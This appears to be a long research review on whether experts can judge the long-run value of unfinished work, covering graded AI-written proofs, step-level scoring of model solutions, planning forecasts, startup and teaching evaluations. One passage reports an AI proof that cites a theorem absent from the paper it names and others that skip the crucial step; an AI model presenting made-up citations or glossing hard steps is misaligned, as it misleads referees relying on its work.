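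Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 mathematicians to judge a single calculus argument and found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians did. The researchers then showed those who had accepted it an objection raised by other mathematicians. Most didn't change their minds, which suggests that they hadn't just overlooked a mistake.

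Mathematicians seem to disagree about whether a proof is valid only in unusual or borderline cases. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians disagreed about one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but there was a strong consensus that the typical proofs were valid.

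Even careful readers often accept steps in a proof on trust. In Weber's study, mathematicians accepted 122 of the 225 statements they could reasonably have questioned (54%) immediately and without comment. In another 19 cases, they hesitated, then accepted the statement after trying some examples. One mathematician accepted a claim about every even power of 3 after checking only that 3² + 1 = 10. The claim is true, and the mathematicians generally chose their examples sensibly, but they were judging whether a step was plausible, not checking that it followed.

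Four of the eight also told Weber that they would be more likely to assume a strange step was wrong if a student had written it. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof* reports a similar result from interviews with nine mathematicians, whose evaluations of identical arguments changed with the supposed author. Considering the author is a sensible way to save time if professional mathematicians make fewer mistakes than students, but it doesn't tell a reader how much to trust a proof by an AI model.

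### Grading AI-written proofs

In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published *First Proof*, a set of ten questions from their own research whose answers they had kept secret, and invited people to try them with AI. Mathematicians discussed the solutions on a message board, but some of the solutions were nearly impossible to check, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department (*First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*). Abouzaid told Scientific American (*As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*) that the models made mistakes that no human who knew the terminology would make. A referee used to human authors may not think to look for such mistakes.

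The organizers therefore arranged formal grading for a second set of ten problems. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, report that two or three specialists graded each of 39 solutions by four AI systems, without knowing which system had written it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Seventeen of the 39 solutions (44%) passed, including at least one for each of seven problems. The systems used models available in May 2026, so the pass rate is already out of date, but the referees' experience is still informative.

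The disagreements that Abouzaid and colleagues describe were mostly matters of degree. Referees hesitated between "essentially flawless" and "minor revisions" for one solution, and between "major revisions" and "reject" for another, but neither choice affected whether the solution passed. This agreement looks better than the even splits in the earlier experiments, perhaps because the referees had a clearer rule, which was to pass any correct and comprehensible solution, however bad its writing or citations. The referees could also ask each other mathematical questions, and several compared the AI's solution with a human one, a comparison that isn't possible when a problem is still open.

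Many of the failed solutions went through the routine parts in meticulous detail and hurried past the hardest step. One was clearly written but had only a vague paragraph about standard methods in place of the crucial argument. Another deduced the answer in a few lines from a theorem that was essentially the whole problem, citing an earlier paper that contains no such theorem. A third claimed that a real result held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", which means everywhere except possibly on a negligible set. The whole difficulty of the problem lay in those exceptions, and the organizers thought a non-specialist would have trouble finding the mistake.

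Checking a sample of the steps is therefore a poor way to judge such a proof. If one of a proof's 50 steps is false, a reader who checks ten at random has only a 20% chance of finding it. A specialist can do much better by starting with the step that ought to be difficult.

### Correct steps that make no progress

Some of the solutions graded "reject" were really unfinished work, and they differed greatly in usefulness. One solution, to a problem about lattices, had no mathematical errors until the very end, but it solved only an easy case and made no progress towards the crux. Another, to a geometry problem, was explicitly presented as incomplete, but its first half went beyond the existing literature and contained some of the ideas in the human proof, although not the most original one.

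The grades also included a forecast of whether mistakes could be fixed. A referee was to choose minor revisions over major ones if he trusted a competent specialist to fix the mistake without anyone checking the correction. One referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to repair a solution about von Neumann algebras, a type of mathematical structure used in quantum theory. Such estimates are judgments of long-run value, but they remain untested because the exercise ended with the grades.

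Such judgments are much easier to test on problems with a short final answer that a program can check. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes PRM800K, a large set of human judgments that OpenAI collected on problems of this kind. People read solutions by a language model and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. A positive step was correct and reasonable, while a neutral one might be technically valid but a poor suggestion. The labels therefore measure mainly correctness and, to a lesser extent, usefulness.

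Later methods estimate a step's value without a human reader. A model continues from the step many times, and the share of continuations that reach the right answer is the estimate. Comparing this share before and after the step gives an estimate of how much progress the step made.

Suppose a weak model has to find the remainder when 3¹⁰⁰ is divided by 8, and 6 of its 20 attempts succeed. After someone adds the step "100 is an even number", 6 of 20 continuations still succeed. The step is correct, and a human labeler might well approve it, but it makes no measurable progress. If the next step is "3² = 9, which leaves a remainder of 1", perhaps 18 of 20 continuations will succeed, because the model only has to rewrite 3¹⁰⁰ as 9⁵⁰. The measured progress from that step is the increase in success rate, 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

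### What sampling gets wrong

Twenty continuations give a very rough estimate. If 6 of 20 succeed before a step and 6 of 20 succeed after it, the 95% interval for the step's progress runs from about −0.28 to 0.28, so the step may have helped or harmed substantially. Narrowing the interval to ±0.05 would take roughly 650 continuations before the step and 650 after it.

The noise does more harm when a program uses the noisy estimates to choose between steps. If 20 possible next steps all leave the model with a 30% chance of success, and the program tries 20 continuations from each, the luckiest step will typically have about ten successes and seem to have a 50% chance. The same selection effect probably made the best-looking AI research proposals so disappointing.

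Some methods discard even more information. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) describes a method that counts a step as good if at least one continuation reaches the right answer. With 20 continuations, a step that leaves only a 5% chance of success would count as good 64% of the time.

Sampling more continuations reduces the noise in an estimate of a step's value, but not the bias. The bias arises because a model can reach the right answer despite a false step, or be too weak to reach it from a good one. Zhang and colleagues studied models that grade mathematical steps in 2025 and found that training on sampled values generally produced worse graders than training on labels from people or from a language model acting as a judge. They attribute this to frequent mislabeling, which occurs because the sampled values depend on the model that finishes the solution.

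One of their main tests was whether a grader could find the first mistake in a solution, which favors human labels because the labelers were looking for mistakes. Sampled values may be more useful for finding a solution. Setlur and colleagues found that a search guided by estimates of progress solved more problems than one guided by a model trained only to recognize correct final answers. Developers may therefore need different labels for the same steps, depending on whether they want to catch errors or decide what to try next.

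Sampling also takes much more human work when the goal is a proof instead of a number. First Proof uses at least two referees per solution, so estimating the value of one step from 20 continuations at that standard would take at least 40 referee reports. Computer proof checkers can do this work if the model writes its proof in a formal language, but most mathematicians still write in ordinary prose.

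### Judging positions in chess and Go

For chess endgames with only a few pieces left, computers have calculated the result of every position under perfect play by both sides. Researchers can therefore tell which moves give up a win or a draw without relying on an engine's estimate.

*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) compared the moves of players of different strengths in a huge number of online chess games with perfect play. Stronger players generally blundered less, but the difficulty of the position predicted blunders much better than the player's rating or the time left on the clock. In some positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones.

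The main measure of difficulty was the share of possible moves that would be blunders. This makes the result less surprising, because even a player moving at random would blunder more often when more of the moves were blunders. Comparing players by their error rates is therefore fair only if they faced equally difficult positions.

The result of perfect play also differs from a player's chance of winning, as the team games with strong and weak engines showed. A player who rejects a theoretically winning line because he knows he could not play it correctly has judged his position well, even though computer analysis would mark his choice as a mistake.

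Expert judgment is least reliable when a good move looks unlike anything experts normally play. For example, top players first took AlphaGo's move 37 for a blunder. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo's model of human play gave the move a probability of about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo chose it because its search through possible continuations rated the resulting position highly. The commentators had to rely on their experience of human games.

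The story of move 37 is good evidence that experts can mistake a strong move for a weak one, but not that they often do. People tend to remember a misjudged move like this one and forget the many strange-looking moves that experts correctly dismissed. Hindsight may also have contributed to the later praise, since AlphaGo won the game. To measure how well experts judge unusual moves, researchers would need to collect many such moves and ask experts to judge them without knowing the results.

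### Expectations overturned in 2026

Before mathematicians spend time on a proof, they have to guess whether the statement is true. The researchers who contributed one of the First Proof problems had shown that every space in a family had one useful property, and spent two or three hours trying to prove that the spaces also had a stronger one. They then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately, as they told Abouzaid and colleagues. All four AI systems later found counterexamples to the related statement in the problem.

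The same kind of mistake can last for decades on a famous question. The ordinary way to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ operations. Mathematicians gradually reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected the final answer to be 2. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

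This changes the value of the earlier work. Anyone who expected the answer to be 2 would have thought that the exponent could still fall by 0.37, when it could fall by only 0.12. By this crude measure, the field was about three times closer to its goal than it seemed. Any attempt to prove that the exponent is 2 was bound to fail, however promising its intermediate steps looked to a referee.

Experts were also wrong about how fast whole numbers can be multiplied. The best known method for multiplying n-digit numbers took about n log n steps, and this was widely thought to be the limit, according to a 2026 note by David Harvey, who co-discovered the method. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes an AI-generated algorithm, published by OpenAI in October 2026, that needs very slightly fewer steps. Even this small improvement means that n log n was not the limit.

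These two cases show that many experts can make the same mistake, so their agreement may be weak evidence. We can't use them to estimate how often mathematicians guess wrong, because surprising answers attract more attention than expected ones.

Experts can also agree that a statement is true but disagree about how close a proof is. The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Lance Fortnow both believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. After a run of AI results in the field, Aaronson wrote in a November 25, 2026 blog post that he felt for the first time "that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far". Fortnow (2026), in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, sees no good approach and stands by an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine."

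## Can people tell from a plan whether a project will succeed?

Aaronson and Fortnow expect the same result but disagree about how long it will take. Anyone judging a plan also has to treat the result and the timing as separate questions. A company can finish an app on schedule that helps nobody, or make a helpful app and still go bankrupt. Researchers have therefore tested three kinds of forecast: how much time and money a project will need, whether the finished work will have its intended effect, and whether a business will do well.

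### How long will it take?

People often expect a project to go to plan even though they know that similar projects ran late. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, call this the planning fallacy. They argue that planners concentrate on the steps of their own project and neglect how long such projects usually take. Each possible delay seems too unlikely to worry about, but there are many of them. If 15 independent problems each have a 5% chance of delaying a building, the chance of avoiding them all is 46%.

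Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their final-year theses. On average, the students expected to need 33.9 more days and took 55.5. These averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. 30% of the students finished by the date they predicted. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished by that date.

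The students' predictions still had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual times, so students who expected to take longer usually did. Multiplying every prediction by 1.64 would have removed the average error without changing that correlation. Asking students for pessimistic dates worked less well. It cut the average underestimate from about 22 days to seven, but the typical error stayed at 23 days because these dates were too late for some students and still too early for others.

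In later experiments, Buehler and colleagues asked students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a task. The students talked mainly about how the coming work would go, and they blamed earlier delays on unusual events that needn't happen again. When the researchers told students to connect their past experiences with the new prediction, their predictions were no longer too optimistic. People who predicted somebody else's finishing time overestimated how long the work would take, so a reviewer may be less optimistic than a plan's author but no more accurate.

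### Software estimates and the lowest bid

On average, software projects take about 30% more effort than planned, and estimates seem to have improved little since the 1980s, according to *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation* (Jørgensen, 2014). Jørgensen reports that the tendency to underestimate effort is strongest when companies bid against each other for work, and absent or even reversed when they develop software for themselves.

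Bidding can produce overruns even if every bidder is unbiased. Suppose a job will take 1,000 hours, and five companies make honest estimates that scatter around that figure with a standard deviation of 200 hours. If the estimates follow a bell curve, the lowest of the five will average about 767 hours. A client who always picks the lowest bid will typically see an overrun of 30%.

Developers are also too sure of their estimates. When they give a range that should contain the true effort 90% of the time, the range is usually too narrow. Jørgensen recommends basing the range on the errors in past estimates instead. Irrelevant information also easily sways estimates. Developers tend to give a lower figure if they know the client's budget or read a request about a "small and simple project".

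Unlike doctors, software experts seem to estimate slightly better than formulas on average. Jørgensen points out that the relationship between a project's size and the effort it takes differs between companies, so a formula fitted to one company's records may be wrong for another. Estimates are also hard to judge because they can affect the outcome. A team given a generous estimate may use all the time available, which makes the estimate look accurate.

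### Why do large projects cost more than planned?

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) analyzed 258 transport projects worth $90 billion. Adjusted for inflation, rail projects cost an average of 44.7% more than estimated at the time of the decision to build, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and roads 20.4% more. The paper concluded that honest error couldn't explain such consistent underestimates and that lying was the best explanation.

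Flyvbjerg has since given optimism a larger role. In a later work quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist (2021), he and Bester attribute overruns to planners who keep underestimating the importance of factors such as geology, market prices and design changes. They also found that the kinds of project with large cost overruns tend to fall well short of their expected benefits.

People can consistently underestimate time and cost without lying. The thesis students had little reason to deceive the interviewer, and Kahneman and Tversky note that people often make such underestimates even when they are penalized for them. But a politician who wants a railway has an obvious motive to understate its price. Selection probably contributes too, because governments are more likely to approve projects whose costs happen to be underestimated or whose benefits happen to be overestimated.

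Researchers can't tell from final costs alone whether planners made honest mistakes or misled people deliberately. They would learn more by comparing planners' official estimates with their private ones. The remedy depends on the answer, because better data can help an honest planner, but a dishonest one has to face some penalty for being wrong.

### Forecasting from similar projects

Kahneman and Tversky proposed correcting for the planning fallacy with a method now called reference-class forecasting. The forecaster chooses a group of similar projects, finds out how they went, and only then considers how the planned project differs.

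Suppose a city estimates that a new railway will cost $1 billion. If the reference class is the rail projects in Flyvbjerg's data, the starting forecast is an overrun of 44.7%, or a cost of $1.447 billion. The city's engineers say that the ground is unusually easy to dig and expect an overrun of only 10%. How far the forecast should move towards their figure depends on how well such opinions have predicted overruns before. If the correlation was 0.3, and the opinions varied about as much as the actual overruns, the forecast is

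44.7% + 0.3 × (10% − 44.7%) = 34.3%,

or a cost of about $1.34 billion. With a correlation of 0, the city should ignore the engineers' opinion, and with a correlation of 1, it should adopt it completely.

Choosing the reference class takes judgment. A broad class provides more data, but its projects may have little in common with the new one. Kahneman and Tversky suggest predicting the percentage overrun instead of the total cost, because a tunnel and a power station can be compared by how far they went over budget. They hadn't systematically tested their procedure. Jørgensen reports that using similar past projects improves software estimates, but very large projects have few precedents.

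By itself, the record can't help a city choose between two proposed railways, since both start from the same percentage overrun.

### Will it have the intended effect?

In early 2025, METR ran a trial that tested two kinds of forecast for the same programming tasks: how long they would take, and how much AI tools would change that time (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI tools. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the programmers could use AI on each task. They also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict AI's effect on completion time.

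| Source | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The size of the slowdown is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 2% to 39% more time), but all the average forecasts were far off. The programmers still had a good idea of which tasks would take longest. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it.

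Doing the work barely changed the programmers' minds about AI, probably because they did each task only once. A programmer who finishes a task in two hours with AI never finds out that it would have taken 100 minutes without it. She can therefore learn from experience how long tasks take without learning whether the tool helps.

AI tools have improved a great deal since then, and their effect has become harder to measure. In a second experiment that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten of the original programmers and 4% less for 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part when they would have to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment for the same reason.

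Held-back tasks distort the estimate only if programmers can tell where AI will help, and they may have some ability to do so. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 12% speedup on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% on all tasks. So the same people who misjudged the average effect in early 2025 may still have had some idea which tasks would benefit most.

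People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent believed AI had tripled their speed. METR's staff gave lower estimates of the value AI added than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

Companies test ideas more routinely on websites, where they can show a new checkout page to a random half of visitors and compare that half's purchases with the other half's. Ron Kohavi and colleagues, who ran many such experiments at Microsoft, found that most of the changes teams had thought worth building failed to improve the measure they were meant to improve. The teams knew their products well, so this is strong evidence that a team's decision to build something doesn't reliably predict that it will work.

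It is weaker evidence that the teams can't tell good ideas from bad ones, because nobody built the ideas they rejected, which might have done much worse. A short experiment may also miss benefits that take months to appear, such as greater customer trust.

### Which businesses will succeed?

A business can fail even if its product works, for instance because a competitor cuts prices or the owner falls ill. In *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, McKenzie and Sansone followed entrants in a Nigerian competition that gave 1,200 people an average of almost $50,000 each to start or expand a business. Twenty business experts scored the plans, which averaged 13,000 words plus financial projections. The experts spent 30 to 45 minutes on a typical plan and didn't know whose it was.

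The organizers awarded 720 of the grants by lottery among the semi-finalists, so the researchers could follow many losing businesses with plans as good as the winners'. They analyzed winners and losers separately so that the grant money wouldn't make the judges look accurate.

The judges' scores had no significant relationship with survival, sales or profits three years later in either group. Among the winners, businesses with higher scores had slightly more employees, but the scores accounted for only about 2% of the variation in employee numbers. The owner's ability to manage, one of the ten parts of the score, predicted all four outcomes among the losers but none among the winners.

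Simple facts about the owners predicted survival somewhat better than the judges' scores did. In the test sample of businesses that lost the competition, 58.8% were operating after three years, and predictions based on the judges' scores were no more accurate than predicting that all of them would survive. Predictions based on a short test in which owners completed visual patterns were right 67.1% of the time, as were those from a model that used a few characteristics chosen by economists, such as age, gender and ability. Machine-learning programs that could use 566 facts were right between 60.2% and 66.2% of the time. The researchers gave the pattern test after the competition, so using it to predict survival assumes that owners would have scored the same when they applied.

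The judges may have had a little skill at spotting exceptional businesses. The businesses whose plans they scored highest included 13% to 16% of those that ended up in the top tenth for employment or profits, compared with 10% for random choice. The other methods typically found about 20%. With only about 21 top businesses in each test, these differences could easily be due to chance.

A government could forecast success perfectly and still not know where its grants would do the most good. A business that would thrive without a grant has high value in the sense used earlier, but a grant may add little to its progress. McKenzie and Sansone report that businesses with higher scores didn't gain more from winning.

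### Why did experts do better with some startups?

Experts did better with very short descriptions in a study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Are “Better” Ideas More Likely to Succeed?* (Scott, Shu and Lubynsky, 2015) examined 652 early business ideas submitted to a free mentoring service. A staff member wrote a plain summary of each idea, and about 144 experienced entrepreneurs and executives read it without meeting the founders, so a persuasive pitch couldn't sway them. The researchers counted how many offered to help with each idea. The median was six, and the founders never learned the number.

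By 2014, 22.4% of the ideas had become businesses with regular sales. Ideas that drew one standard deviation more interest from mentors were 5.4 percentage points more likely to reach that stage, or 3.8 points after adjusting for features such as the industry and whether the founders had applied for a patent. The unadjusted figure corresponds to a weak correlation of about 0.13, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation. The mentors were also saying which projects they wanted to join, and some simply chose ideas they found interesting.

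The mentors' judgments predicted success almost only for ventures in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices. The mentors couldn't tell which ventures in consumer products, consumer websites or business software would succeed. *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, the published version of the study, found the same split among 537 ventures.

A lack of expertise probably doesn't explain this. Few mentors had worked mainly on consumer websites, but about a fifth had worked mainly on business software, and they couldn't tell which ideas would succeed there either. Interest from mentors with little or no experience in an idea's industry also predicted success better than interest from specialists did. But there were few specialists, so their combined interest was a noisier measure.

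Scott and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how much an idea changes after the experts read about it. A company with a patented medical device will probably try to sell that device, but a web company can test one product this month and a different one the next, so even an accurate judgment of its first idea may be little help in judging the business it later becomes. Consistent with this, the mentors did best with technical ideas that came from academic research or already had a patent application.

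The Nigerian results may have the same cause, since most of those businesses probably didn't depend on a patented invention either. But the studies differ in other ways. The MIT measure combined the opinions of more than a hundred people, while each Nigerian plan seems to have had one main judge, whose score would be much noisier. The Nigerian plans had also passed a screening that removed about three quarters of the applicants, whereas the mentoring service accepted almost anyone eligible. The MIT study measured whether a product ever reached the market, which may depend more on the idea than profits three years later do.

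## Can people tell which advice and teaching will help?

Founders who find mentors still have to decide which of their mentors' advice to follow. People usually judge advice or a lesson as soon as they receive it, but its value depends on how they do afterwards. To check these judgments, researchers have asked people how much some advice or teaching helped them and then measured how much it actually did.

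### Mistaking more advice for better advice

In *Tips From the Top*, Levari, Gilbert and Wilson (2022) tested advice about Word Scramble, a game in which players have one minute to find words in a grid of 16 letters. They asked 100 people to play six rounds and write tips for future players. Another 2,085 people then played six rounds, and some of them read one randomly chosen adviser's tips after the first round.

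Tips from the best players were no more useful, on average, than tips from the others. But people who received the best players' tips thought the advice had helped them more, even though they knew nothing about their adviser. The best players also believed they had given the best advice. An experiment with darts had similar results.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don't Always Give Better Advice* reports that the researchers looked for the reason by having two assistants code the advice for seven features, including how articulate, authoritative and easy to act on it was. Only the number of suggestions consistently predicted how helpful people found the advice, and the best players made more of them. That number did not correlate with how much the advice helped.

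One possible explanation is that a long list contains more suggestions than anyone can use at once. The players had only five one-minute rounds to apply what they had read. Young (2022) points out in *Top performers don't always provide the best advice* that longer advice might have been more useful if they'd had more time to absorb it. The players misjudged its effect on the next five minutes of play, but nobody measured its effect a month later.

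Like METR's programmers, the players had little chance to learn from experience, because each tried only one adviser's tips. And if all 100 sets of tips were about equally good, there was little difference to notice. Advisers averaged at most about 21 readers each, too few to show reliably whose tips worked best.

The result may not apply to advice about what to do, as opposed to how to do it. For example, an investor who can't teach anyone to choose stocks may still know which ones to buy.

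### Do students know how much they have learned?

In *Tips From the Top*, people saw a difference in usefulness where there was none. Harvard students made a worse mistake when they compared two teaching methods, because they rated the less effective one higher. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) randomly divided 149 physics students into two groups, and each group had one active class and one passive class. In the active class, students tried to solve problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solutions. In the passive class, the instructor gave a polished lecture with the same handouts and solutions. At the end of each class, the students rated how much they had learned and took a 12-question test.

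Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active class than after the lecture, but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. If both measures roughly follow bell curves, a random student from the active class would outscore a random student from the lecture about 63% of the time, but would report learning less about 65% of the time.

In later interviews, 15 of 17 students described the active classes as disjointed, and 14 mentioned frustration or confusion. Deslauriers and colleagues think students took the effort these classes required as a sign that they weren't learning. Students who thought the instructor was effective also felt they had learned more, which the researchers interpret as an effect of smooth delivery. This is weak evidence for that interpretation, because "the instructor was effective" and "I learned a great deal" are nearly the same opinion.

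The experiment compared two methods, so it doesn't show that the students who felt they had learned the most had learned the least. The students who started out knowing more physics were better at judging how much they had learned.

Medical students in Texas had the opposite reaction to active classes. Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 146 second-year students (*Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, 2024). The table gives the effect of active teaching in standard deviations.

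| Students | Effect on test score | Effect on felt learning |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard physics students | +0.46 | −0.56 |
| Medical students | +0.27 | +0.56 |
| Medical students with higher first-year grades | +0.05 | +0.48 |
| Medical students with lower first-year grades | +0.48 | +0.64 |

Overall, the medical students were right to prefer the active sessions. But the half with higher grades felt they had learned much more, even though their scores had hardly changed. Their feelings reflected how much they enjoyed the method more than how much difference it made.

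The medical students may have found the active sessions more pleasant because they discussed multiple-choice questions for only a minute or two at a time, while the physics students struggled with problems they didn't know how to solve. The medical students had also worked in teams during their first year. Other studies have found mixed reactions. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that 67.5% of students in courses with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in courses with little. *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge* (Allen and Baughman, 2016) reports that in a trial with 39 students, an active workshop improved students' knowledge and confidence but not their ratings of the workshop.

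The Harvard and Texas students took their tests immediately after class, so they were judging what they had just learned. That should be easier than predicting what they would still remember or be able to use a year later.

### Course ratings and final exams

Universities often use students' ratings of their teachers to decide whom to hire and promote. Researchers usually check these ratings by comparing sections of a course that have different teachers but the same final exam. If students can recognize good teaching, the sections that give higher ratings should do better on the exam.

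Cohen's 1981 meta-analysis combined 68 such studies and found an average correlation of 0.43. Universities and textbooks have relied on this figure for decades, but Uttl, White and Gonzalez argue in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (2017) that it is an artifact of small studies. A correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant in a study of five sections, but only 0.28 in a study of 50. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will tend to report very large correlations. Results from small studies also vary widely, and two from 1953, with five sections each, found correlations of about 0.89 and −0.80.

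A 2009 meta-analysis by Clayson found an average correlation between ratings of teaching and learning of 0.33 when every study counted equally, but 0.13 when larger studies counted for more. When Uttl and colleagues corrected Cohen's data for the bias from small studies, the correlation fell from 0.43 to 0.27. Their own, more complete meta-analysis found no significant correlation, and they concluded that ratings and learning are unrelated.

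That conclusion is a little too strong, since a correlation can be small without being zero. But even a correlation of 0.27 would mean that ratings account for only about 7% of the variation in exam results between sections. At that correlation, a university that promoted the higher-rated of two teachers would choose the one with better exam results about 59% of the time.

### Course ratings and later courses

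A final exam comes too early to measure everything a course is supposed to achieve. Introductory calculus, for example, helps engineers mostly in their later studies. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (2010), Carrell and West followed 10,534 students at the United States Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random. Everyone in a course takes the same exam, and the calculus professors mark it together, so a lenient professor can't raise his own students' scores. Students also have to take the later courses that depend on calculus, even if they disliked it.

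Students tended to give higher ratings to calculus professors whose classes did well on the calculus exam (rank correlation 0.36), but the students of higher-rated professors tended to do worse in later courses (−0.31). Under the usual bell-curve assumption, the higher-rated of two professors would have the better calculus results about 62% of the time and the better later results about 40% of the time. The professor whose students did worst in later courses had the sixth-best ratings.

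The correlation with the calculus exam is close to Cohen's figure, so Cohen could be right about final exams even if ratings are a bad guide to long-run value.

Students of more experienced professors did worse in calculus but better in later courses. Carrell and West suggest that less experienced professors may stick closely to the material on the exam, which all the professors see in advance, while more experienced ones teach a broader understanding. This is a guess, because they had no records of what happened in class.

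Carrell and West also report a rank correlation of −0.68 between professors' effects on the calculus exam and on later courses, but this figure probably exaggerates the negative relationship. The variances and covariance they estimated directly imply a correlation of only about −0.15, which isn't statistically significant. An earlier version of their study also found that, across all subjects, ratings were merely poor predictors of later results. It is therefore safer to conclude that ratings fail to identify the professors who help most in the long run than that students consistently prefer the worst ones.

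Separate evidence does point to a negative relationship between teachers' ratings and their students' later grades, though. *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors* (Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, 2011) studied students who entered Bocconi University in Milan in 1998 and were randomly assigned to classes. Teachers who were one standard deviation better at improving later grades had ratings about half a standard deviation lower, enough to move a teacher from the middle of the ranking to the 31st percentile. Teachers whose students did well in the course itself had higher ratings, as at the Air Force Academy.

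Students would have had trouble noticing these differences even if they had tried. At both universities, a teacher who was one standard deviation better than average raised later grades by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and each student usually had only one teacher per course. This could explain why ratings don't predict later results, but it wouldn't explain a negative correlation.

Braga and colleagues propose that good teachers make students work harder, and that students rate a course partly by how unpleasant the work was. Two other findings support this. Ratings agreed better with teachers' effects on later grades in classes with more high-ability students, who presumably found the work easier. Students also gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days, although the university had asked them about the whole course, so how they felt at the time evidently affected their ratings.

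Neither university asked students to predict their later grades. A student who gives a demanding teacher a low rating may be accurately reporting that she disliked the course. If the university treats that rating as a forecast of her later grades, the university is making the mistake.

### Predicting the results of classroom interventions

Education experts have tried to make such forecasts from written descriptions. Štefánik, Nehyba and colleagues (2026), in *Edustories*, collected 1,492 accounts by trainee teachers in Czech schools of a pupil's difficult behavior, what the teacher did about it and what happened next. Five experts judged which of three outcomes followed in 310 of these cases, without being told the answer. Their judgments matched the outcome between 57% and 64% of the time. Always predicting long-term success would have been right about 62% of the time, because most of the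 cases were long-term successes.

The table shows the average of the five experts' judgments for each outcome.

| Actual outcome | Judged a failure | Judged a short-term success | Judged a long-term success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 32% | 55% | 13% |
| Short-term success | 17% | 29% | 54% |
| Long-term success | 6% | 22% | 72% |

The experts were still much better at recognizing that an intervention would work at all than at recognizing whether the improvement would last. Their pairwise accuracy, counting ties as half, was about 81% when one intervention had failed and the other was a long-term success. It was about 60% when one was a short-term success and the other a long-term success.

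The figures for failures are very uncertain, because the paper's percentages imply that only about 12 cases were failures. (The paper gives the share of failures as 31%, but this doesn't fit its other results.) Failures were so rare that only about 12% of the cases the experts judged to be failures really were.

The way the researchers converted the experts' judgments may also have made the experts look more optimistic than they were. The experts rated how appropriate each intervention was, from −2 to +2, rather than predicting its outcome, and the researchers counted a rating of −1 or 0 as a prediction of short-term success. They therefore recorded a prediction of success even when an expert thought an intervention was somewhat inappropriate and might have expected it to fail.

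The experts gave the same label about 83% of the time, so they agreed with each other much more than with the outcomes. The same was true of the two engineers who ranked Simula's four systems.

Štefánik and colleagues also tested six openly available language models, none of them among the largest. The best was right 58% of the time. On average, the models recognized more of the failures than the experts did (46%) but fewer of the long-term successes (50%).

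The trainees reported the outcomes of their own decisions. They wrote the accounts during their teaching practice, so they may not have stayed at the school long enough to know whether an improvement lasted.

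## Why do fluency, confidence and polish mislead judges?

Nobody can see the long-run value of an unfinished step, so people infer it from cues, which are visible features such as neat code, a confident tone or an equation. Some cues are good evidence that a step will help, but others add only surface plausibility, making a step look good whether or not it helps. Judges who agree on a wrong answer, as the Czech education experts and Simula's two engineers sometimes did, may have drawn the same wrong conclusion from the same cues.

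### The lens model

In the 1950s, the psychologist Egon Brunswik described this kind of inference with his lens model. Each cue may be linked to the outcome strongly, weakly or not at all, and the judge gives each cue some weight. The more closely the weights match the actual strength of the links, the more accurate the judgment.

Suppose a code reviewer looks at two cues: how thoroughly the programmer tested a change, and how neatly he wrote it. Thorough testing has a correlation of 0.6 with success, neatness has a correlation of 0.2, and the two cues are uncorrelated. If the reviewer gives testing three times as much weight as neatness, her predictions will have a correlation of 0.63 with success, the best possible with these cues. If she reverses the weights, the correlation falls to 0.38. If she ignores neatness, it is still 0.60.

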